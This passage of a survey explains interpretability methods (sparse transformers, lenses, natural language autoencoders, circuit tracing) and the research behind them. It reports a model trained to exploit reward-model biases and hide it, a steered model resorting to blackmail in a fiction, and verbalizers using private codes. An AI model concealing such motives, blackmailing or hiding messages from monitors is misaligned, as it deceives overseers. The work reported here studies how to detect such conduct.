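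Researchers also lack a general measure of how simple a component is. They use rank and frequency of use as proxies, but a rank-one matrix can still take part in a complicated computation once its output passes through the neurons' nonlinear function. The method for grouping subcomponents relies only on which ones are needed at the same token, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts work at different positions, as attention often requires.

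### Building networks that come apart easily

Researchers can train a network whose parts are easier to separate, instead of decomposing a finished one. Early attempts mostly targeted activations. SoLU, an activation function from 2022, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share within the layer, so strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. Other models applied TopK to their neurons. Sharkey and colleagues report that many such models performed worse than ordinary ones and still had superposition. Superposition can persist because restricting neuron activations doesn't stop features from overlapping in the residual stream.

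OpenAI's more recent attempt restricts the weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. They started with dense matrices and tightened the limit over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also limited the activations at certain points in the model, allowing at most a quarter to be nonzero at each.

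A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few numbers in the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many of these numbers uses up scarce connections, so training favours keeping each concept in one place. The team could also make a model wider without adding nonzero weights, which gives concepts more room.

To test whether this made the models easier to understand, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do it with everything else held at its average activation. The set had to give the right answer a probability of about 86%. The sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only these small circuits from the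 intact model also badly damaged its performance on the tasks.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first layer activates on either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. In total, the circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network.

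The team used a second circuit to predict a failure, which they then confirmed. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, so a higher average indicates deeper nesting. The average falls in a long list, so the team expected the model to underestimate the depth. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The confirmed prediction is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, because it concerned inputs that the team hadn't used to find the circuit.

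These examples come from three tasks that Gao and colleagues chose for close study because their circuits looked simple, and each task still took a researcher about a day. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the team left out for simplicity have another 1,217. On harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, although less so than in dense models.

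*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights in OpenAI's coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed the paper's checks, far more than in the dense ones. The paper also counts zeros as trivially interpretable. This is fair when describing the whole network, since a missing connection needs no explanation, but it makes the overall percentage a poor measure of success. In a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000, 99.9% of the weights would count as interpretable even if none of the nonzero weights had been explained.

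### Can a sparse model compete, or teach us about a dense one?

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Better training methods could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect it to close. AI chips multiply solid blocks of numbers, and an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, does this about 16 times as fast as the scattered arithmetic that irregular zeros require. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring to move each weight separately. The team also hasn't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making a model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both ability and interpretability, but allowing more nonzero weights improves ability and reduces interpretability.

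Sparse models of this kind are therefore unlikely to replace leading commercial ones. Their value depends on whether dense models work in similar ways. Sparse and dense models mostly do badly at predicting the same tokens, and they match about as much as two dense models trained from different random weights. They also make the same mistake on long lists. But both findings are about behaviour, and two models can make the same mistake for different reasons.

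To connect the internals of sparse and dense models, OpenAI's researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense one. Before each attention block and MLP, one map translates dense activations into sparse ones and another translates them back. Training requires these translations to be accurate and requires a mixed network, which switches from one model to the other partway through, to make the same predictions as the dense model.

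The team then changed a single channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one. When they altered the channel for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. Altering a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These tests, both on four-layer models, show that some sparse channels correspond to something the dense model uses, but the dense model could still compute it by different steps. Each bridge also works much like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so anything it fails to translate stays unexplained.

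Gao and colleagues suggest two ways to use sparse models despite the extra compute they need. One is to build a series of sparse models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for circuits that also appear in dense models. The other is to bridge a large dense model to a sparse one only on a narrow range of text, such as examples of deception or refusal.

Parameter decomposition could help check the results, because it works on the dense model's own weights. Researchers could bridge a small dense model to a sparse one, decompose the dense model with VPD, and compare the parts each method finds for closing quotation marks. If VPD also found one part that locates the opening mark and another that carries its type, the sparse circuit would probably describe the dense model too. Very different parts would suggest that the bridge had matched the two models' activations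 but not how they compute them.

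## Describing a component or an activation in words

No method of dividing a network names the parts it produces. Parameter decomposition produces numbered subcomponents and an SAE produces numbered latents, and researchers still have to work out what each one does. They can describe a part by its cause, meaning which inputs activate it (for example, "active on French text"), or by its effect, meaning what it changes in the rest of the computation (for example, "makes French words more likely"). One description doesn't follow from the other, because a part that detects French might help the model translate the text into English.

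### Labels from the strongest examples

Most labels describe causes. Researchers run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages on which a neuron or latent is most active, and look for what these have in common. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this for neurons in GPT-2 in 2023, and others later applied the procedure to SAE latents:

1. A language model reads the passages, with the activation at each token, and writes a short label.
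2. A second model, or another copy of the first, receives only the label and some text, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the two are unrelated.

A label can score well even if it misses one of a neuron's meanings. Suppose a neuron is fully active on ten of 1,000 tokens and inactive on the rest. Eight of the ten are the only French words in the sample, and the other two are names of poisons. Predictions based on the label "French words" would correlate with the real activations at 0.89 but miss the two tokens that matter most to someone looking for dangerous content.

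A label can also describe something that only correlates with what a neuron responds to. The score can't separate the two when they occur together in the test text, so a label that scores well may fail on different data. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the OpenAI team recognised this limit.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that labels based on a single dataset can be misleading. They took directions in the activations of BERT, a language model from Google, and collected the sentences in each of several datasets that activated each direction most strongly. The top sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but those from another dataset shared a different theme for the same direction. They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly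 to the datasets, each of which covers only a small part of possible English. Someone who had used only one dataset would have had a convincing label and no sign that anything was wrong. They therefore advise testing every label on several datasets, which can expose a bad label but can't guarantee that the direction has a single meaning.

### The logit lens and two features for "green"

The quickest way to describe an effect is the logit lens. It takes the model's final step, in which a matrix W_U turns the last vector into token scores, and applies it to an activation h from an earlier layer:

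softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers also multiply a latent's decoder direction by W_U to see which tokens it promotes most. Both methods skip the layers in between, so they measure only a component's direct effect on the output. If a later layer turns a France direction into a Paris direction, the logit lens does not show it. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), earlier work also found that the readings are biased towards certain tokens, are unreliable in early layers and fail entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

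In a May 2026 update, Anthropic describes a case in which neither a feature's strongest-activating examples nor the logit lens reveals what the feature does. When the model is asked for the colour of grass, two transcoder latents are active on the same token. Both respond to coding text about green and promote words related to green. Yet inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

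The two latents feed into different latents, which explained the difference. Anthropic's researchers ranked these downstream latents by connection strength, weighted by how often each connected pair is active together. The latent that mattered for grass was connected to latents for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other was connected to latents for hexadecimal colour codes, which suggested that it would matter for questions about those codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited this second latent, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

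They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group. The score is 0 if the right feature always comes first and 1 if it always comes last, so random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right one |
|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
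| Strongest examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the standard descriptions, Opus did barely better than guessing, partly because the researchers chose features whose standard descriptions looked alike. Even with all three kinds of information, Opus scored only 29% of the way from guessing to a perfect ranking, and ten groups are too few for a precise estimate. The method also helped in one safety test. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of talking about it. Only that feature, when strengthened, made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a fictional scenario.

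### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from July 2026, includes the layers that the logit lens skips. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each number of one vector for a small change in each number of another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the lens for layer ℓ by the average

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at position t and h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector at the same or a later position t′. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. The readout is then softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ·h_ℓ)), and the logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ changes nothing.

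For example, suppose a single layer remains, and it adds (v·x)u to the residual stream x, where v is a direction of length 1 for France and u is a direction for Paris. Its Jacobian is I + uvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Applied to v, this gives v + u, so the readout includes "Paris" as well as whatever v promotes directly. If the layer did this in only one context out of ten, the average Jacobian would be I + 0.1uvᵀ, and "Paris" would get a tenth of the weight. Anthropic's researchers average over contexts because they want to know what an activation generally disposes the model to say, rather than how one prompt uses it. As a result, an effect that occurs only in rare circumstances can almost vanish from the readout.

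An older fix, the tuned lens, trains a separate map for each layer to match the model's final output. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Anthropic's researchers consider this insufficient because, when a question requires an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip that step and give the final answer. This happens because it is trained to predict the output rather than to find what the activation causes.

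The Jacobian lens can show such intermediate steps. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the readout in the middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts were mostly noise, and in the last few layers they switched to the next token. Researchers can also use the lens to intervene, because each token has its own direction at each layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts this as an advantage over the other two.

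How much the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens probably depends on the model and the task. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applied both lenses to the language model Minerva-7B to find answers that were present in the activations but that the model did not output. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the network, the Jacobian lens found 25 such cases and the logit lens found 21. The paper warns that the count alone doesn't show which lens is right where they disagree.

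Anthropic's October 2026 refinement, the J++ lens, tries to reduce noise. The original lens averages over all positions equally, including some with very noisy gradients. J++ sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard clusters with poor readouts. It also changes how gradients pass backwards through the network and filters out spurious tokens. Anthropic reports that J++ finds intermediate steps more reliably than the original, but asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

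### Models trained to describe activations

Lenses return ranked lists of tokens, which people must still interpret. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on questions with known answers, on classification tasks and on predicting the text around an activation. More varied training gave better results on unfamiliar tasks. In one test, they fine-tuned a model to play Taboo, in which it had to make the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the goal and the secret word from the model's activations.

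Such successes are hard to interpret because an activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct this text and answer from it as any reader could, without reporting anything about the model's own processing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what the describing model could work out from the original input. An oracle can also take hints from the question. One oracle that Anthropic trained made up a story about memorable brand names when asked why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks.

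Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study:

- **The verbalizer** receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
- **The reconstructor** receives only these paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation.

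Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the activation and ĥ is its reconstruction. An SAE has much the same aim, but it represents the activation as a list of active latents instead of English text. No gradient can pass through the verbalizer's text because the verbalizer chooses words one at a time, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller reconstruction error.

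This objective does not require readable text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source text, and then penalised the verbalizer for writing in a very different style. Without the summaries, the text in some early runs became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. The summaries alone explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

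The resulting descriptions have led to discoveries that other methods confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA text mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the team to training data where someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In another experiment, NLA text suggested that a model completing a couplet planned to end on "rabbit". The team edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and related words to match. They then reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. "Rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" or "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time.

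An NLA uses about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### An audit of a deliberately misaligned model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help find a hidden motive. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on fabricated documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the target. The agent succeeded if its report went beyond identifying the odd behaviours and established that the target knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

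According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with NLAs succeeded in 12% to 15% of investigations without access to the target's training data. Agents without NLAs succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Most investigations with NLAs still failed. NLAs mostly helped agents connect odd behaviours to their causes, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

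Several details limit what this result shows about reading activations. The verbalizer was initialized from the misaligned model itself, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the fabricated study, even though its NLA training used only generic text. When it mentioned the study, it could have been drawing on the activation or on its own weights. An auditor may not care which, but the difference matters if the text is meant to describe what the target was computing at that moment. The result also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model didn't mention reward models. When agents could search the pretraining documents, they often found the fake study almost at once, so NLAs gave no benefit.

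### Does a good reconstruction make the text true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that NLA text contains invented details. In the couplet experiment, the text included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. They found that themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Readers can check a quotation against the prompt, but not a claim about what the model is planning. Anthropic therefore reads the text for themes and looks for independent evidence before trusting a finding.

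Outside researchers have since measured how common these inventions are in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*). Between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Some of these claims may still have been true of the activation, since a correct guess about what comes next would also lack support in the text. But many were plain errors. For example, when a text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the NLA gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

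These incorrect names may still help the reconstructor, because "Ellzell" shares its ending with "Grizzell". Given only text from the same NLAs, another model could also pick the true continuation of a passage from ten options about 97% to 99% of the time. In reruns on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of such claims stayed roughly flat.

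*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested whether the reconstructor can distinguish false claims from true ones by changing 1,517 specific claims in one released NLA's descriptions to false alternatives. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because a control detected topics known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. The reconstruction score seems to depend on the text's general meaning, since paraphrasing the text did little harm but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction.

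In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor to pick which of two descriptions better fit an activation. It picked the right description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim falsified, accuracy was only 60.2% over 35 comparisons (standard error 6.7 points), which is compatible with guessing. The experiment also had to treat the autoencoder's own text as the true description, which is doubtful if much of that text is wrong.

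Training on reconstruction can fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues consider targets and reconstructions of length 1. If μ is the average of all the activations compatible with a text, the lowest possible expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero, so the lowest expected error is 2. Text that correctly says "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two, left and right, also average to zero, so the error is still 2.

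Lek and colleagues reward such information by giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and training it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", knowing that the answer is horizontal now helps. The change kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. They acknowledge that the new objective may still reward false wording if it helps the prediction.

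Šekrst and Geld conclude that if an activation can be reconstructed from a text, the text contains enough information to identify the activation but may not describe it correctly. A serial number could also identify an activation without describing it. They apply the same argument to Anthropic's finding that NLAs detect when a model suspects it is being tested. The NLA text mentioned evaluation less often after researchers made the prompts more realistic, but this would also happen if the activation represented only that a prompt looks artificial.

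Interventions can rule out some descriptions of an activation but still leave several possible. In a toy setting, a system prompt promised Claude Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, and the model usually gave an even number even though the user had asked for an odd one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and steered the model with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. This is good evidence that the activation affects the choice of number. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, the activation could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

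A description could also be useful if it helps someone predict what the model does on a changed prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested an AI agent on this task and found that none of the interpretability techniques studied improved its predictions. According to Lek and colleagues, these techniques included NLAs. For now, NLA text is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence for them.

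### Concepts without a word

All of these descriptions use existing words. The Jacobian lens in its basic form has one direction per token, so it can only approximate a concept that takes a phrase to express. An NLA can combine words freely, but the penalty for departing from Claude's style discourages the verbalizer from coining new ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor might be unable to state its trigger, even if other techniques can detect it. The 20–40% of variance that their NLAs fail to reconstruct might include such information, or it might be ordinary detail that didn't fit into 500 tokens.

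Researchers can describe some concepts that have no name. For example, they can partly describe the protein latents without a clear biological meaning by their role in predicting a cell's output. Other concepts need mathematics. Researchers can say in words that Claude 3.5 Haiku's counting curve represents the number of characters in the current line, but they need geometry to explain how the model uses the curve.

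Researchers could also let the verbalizer invent words, but an invented word for a real concept would look exactly like a private code. Dingeto found such codes in small artificial settings, where verbalizers used false wording that only their own reconstructors could decode. A separately trained reconstructor couldn't use that wording, which exposed the code. But it would also fail on a new word for a real concept, because it would never have seen the word. Researchers would first have to give it examples of activations that produced the word, then test whether it could use the word on new ones. Success would show that the word marks a regularity in the activations. To find out what the regularity does, they would still have to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted.

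## Circuits and why their analysis is hard to scale

Even if researchers could describe every part of a network, they would still have to find out how the parts work together. The usual way to do this is to treat the network as a graph. Its nodes are parts such as attention heads, neurons or latents, and its edges are the routes by which one part's output reaches another. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that carries out a particular task. Finding one usually takes five steps:

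1. Choose a task with many similar prompts and an answer that is easy to score.
2. Draw the network as a graph, which means deciding what counts as a part.
3. Find the parts that matter, by ablation or patching.
4. Describe what each of them does.
5. Check the result, for example by running the model with everything outside the circuit ablated.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. On prompts made from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits.

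The nodes were attention heads at particular token positions. To ablate a head, the team replaced its output with the head's average output over sentences that followed the same template but contained three unrelated names. This preserves what all the sentences share, such as their grammar, and removes information about which name occurs twice.

The team worked backwards from the answer with a method they call path patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for everything that comes later. Path patching changes it only for a chosen receiver, and only along routes that don't pass through other heads. The team first found the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that determine where those look, and so on. In the order in which the model runs them, the main steps are:

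- **Duplicate token heads** work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Another group, called induction heads, produces a similar signal by a different route.
- **S-inhibition heads** work at the last position. They pick up this signal and make the next group of heads attend less to "John". The signal consists mostly of where the first "John" is, and less of the name itself.
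- **Name mover heads** also work at the last position. They attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two other groups of heads complicate this account. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to, and the team speculates that they limit the penalty for confident mistakes. The team found the second group, backup name mover heads, when it ablated all three name movers at once. It expected the model to fail, but the model's lead fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. Of the eight strongest replacements, only four had closely resembled name movers before the ablation. The team suspects that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Whatever the cause, ablation shows how a network behaves without a part, and the remaining parts may then do things they don't do when that part is in place.

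The full circuit has 26 heads and keeps 87% of the model's lead when everything else in the attention layers is ablated. But a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads scored about as well, so this kind of faithfulness score can't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs running without explaining them, although the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated.

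The team did use the circuit to predict a way to make the model fail. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so a second mention of "Mary" should lead the model to the wrong answer. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra mention was of "John". The team concedes that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

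### Searching automatically, and the cost of a cheap estimate

The third step is the easiest to automate. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and others published an algorithm that starts at the output and works backwards through the graph. It patches one edge at a time and permanently removes the edge if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining edges form the proposed circuit.

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Testing all of them on 100 pairs of prompts would take over three million runs. The result can also depend on the order of the tests. If either of two parts can do the same job alone, removing the first one tested changes nothing, so the algorithm discards it and keeps the other.

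Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. Suppose again that a researcher patches an activation a from the prompt about Italy into the prompt about France, and that d is the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris". The estimated effect is

d_patched − d_France ≈ (a_Italy − a_France) · ∂d/∂a,

which is the change in the activation times the gradient of the output measure. The researcher runs each prompt once to get the activations. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, then gives the gradient for every activation in the French run. Two forward runs and one backward pass therefore provide estimates for all the parts at once. For an edge, the researcher multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

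The estimate assumes that the output continues to change at the rate measured at the starting point. This fails badly for a saturated unit, which is so close to its maximum or minimum that small changes in its input have almost no effect. For example, suppose a head divides its attention between two positions. The first position's share is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the difference between their scores. If s is 6 in the French run, the share is 0.9975 and its gradient is only about 0.0025. If s is −6 in the Italian run, patching lowers the share to 0.0025, a change of −0.995. The estimated change is −12 × 0.0025, or about −0.03, so a search would probably discard this connection even though it shifts nearly all of the head's attention from one position to the other.

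The estimate can also be too large. If s starts at 0 and patching raises it to 6, the estimate is 1.5, about three times the real change of 0.4975. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two values helps. In the first case, five evenly spaced points from 6 to −6 give an estimate of −0.83. But each point needs more computation, and the method still considers one part at a time, so it can miss backups. Researchers can use the faster gradient estimate to shortlist parts, then measure the effects of those parts by actually patching them.

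### Attribution graphs

A graph of attention heads is often too coarse, because one head can do many unrelated things. In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which describes how to build an attribution graph that uses latents as nodes instead. The graph traces how a model arrived at one output token on one prompt.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's MLPs. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token. The replacement is far from exact. On a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test excluded the easiest predictions by using only cases that the original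 got right with less than 80% confidence.

To study a particular prompt, the team therefore corrects the replacement model. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the latents failed to rebuild at each point. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each position) and the divisors used for rescaling at their values from the original run. The corrected model then has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt.

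With these parts frozen, the effect of one latent on another's input is linear. The edge from latent s to latent t has the weight

A = a_s · w,

where a_s is the activation of s and w says how much the input of t rises for each unit of that activation, summed over all direct routes between them. If a "Texas" latent is active at 4 and w is 0.5, it adds 2 to the other latent's input. As in attribution patching, this is an activation times a derivative. Here the contributions add up exactly to each latent's input, so saturation causes no error within the frozen model. The freezing itself is an approximation, however, since changing a latent in the real model could also change where its heads attend.

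The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The team prunes it by keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes can remain, so researchers read the examples on which each latent is active and group similar latents by hand into "supernodes".

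### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could have worked out the state first, or relied on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains both routes. In the longer one, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. The word "capital" activates latents that promote the names of capitals, and together with the Texas latents these activate others that promote "Austin". The shorter route consists of direct edges from Dallas to "Austin". Another latent, which resembles the negative heads in GPT-2, lowers the score of "Austin" in contexts where that word is likely to come next.

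The team tested the graph by changing the latents in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group became less active, the group that promotes capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with the California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

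The swap is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not lead to Sacramento. It is weaker evidence for the details, because the team changed whole groups of latents at once, and replacing Texas with places that are not US states sometimes needed a larger change. Some effects on other latents also follow automatically from holding earlier layers fixed, so Lindsey and colleagues put more weight on the change in the model's answer.

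### The other three quarters of prompts

The team judged that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. They also call their published cases a biased sample and say that even these explain only a small part of what the model does.

Many failures come from the frozen attention patterns. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not that an attention head attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this mechanism in small models, so Ameisen and colleagues admit that the new method can look like a step backwards. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in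 the question, but omits how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

Tracing also stops at error nodes, because they affect other nodes but have no incoming edges. The model refused a malware request that the team had written with scrambled capitals and spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

A latent can also matter because it is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and familiar names such as Michael Jordan suppress them. A graph that includes only active latents can't show this suppression. Researchers found it by comparing prompts about familiar names with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but this method requires knowing which prompts to compare.

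Finally, the replacement model may reach the same activations by different steps from the original model. On a prompt about capitals, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a chain of seven latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into latents in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but hides an interaction in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other. When the team made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over many layers.

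### Attention, and other models

The natural way to include attention is to split a head's score into a sum over pairs of latents, one at each position, much as parameter decomposition does with subcomponents. In the Aunt Sally example, a large term might pair "the current word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". The number of pairs makes this difficult. With 235 active latents at each position, one score could have about 55,000 terms, and several heads may be involved. In a joint report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other groups mention an extension of attribution graphs that accounts for attention. When the report was written, nobody had reproduced the extension on open models.

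The basic method has spread more easily. In May 2025, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released a library for tracing circuits in open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Users have since generated over 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia. Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model than Claude, also activates Texas latents and has shortcuts from Dallas when it answers "Austin". *ADAG* (2026) cites a very similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B.

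A replication on GPT-2 by Goodfire's researchers gave less tidy results. They studied how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Some latents were active only for years ending near 11 and promoted larger numbers. Others promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help the model pick a later year. An earlier study had described the same ability quite differently. The joint report suggests that the narrow latents probably reflect how sparse transcoders are trained.

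### Several obstacles to scale

Larger models have more parts, and the number of combinations of parts grows even faster. The 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit form 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample of them for hidden backups. The 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku form about 450 trillion pairs. Sparsity makes a single prompt manageable to analyze because few latents are active on it. But a map of the whole model has to cover every pair, including many with large weights that have no effect because the two latents are never active together.

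Longer texts also make circuits harder to analyze, even in a small model. At 235 active latents per token, a 50-token prompt has about 12,000 latent nodes and up to 69 million pairs of nodes. A text 100 times as long has 100 times as many nodes and 10,000 times as many pairs. Each graph also explains only one output token, so a 1,000-token answer or a long chain of reasoning would need many graphs and some way to connect them.

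People then have to read the graphs. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding a circuit takes a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues estimate one or two hours for a trained reader when the method works, plus more for follow-up tests. At two hours each, the graphs on Neuronpedia would take one person about seven working years to read. Faster computers don't speed up the reading, and people make mistakes. Even in simple addition, Anthropic's team thought a latent represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

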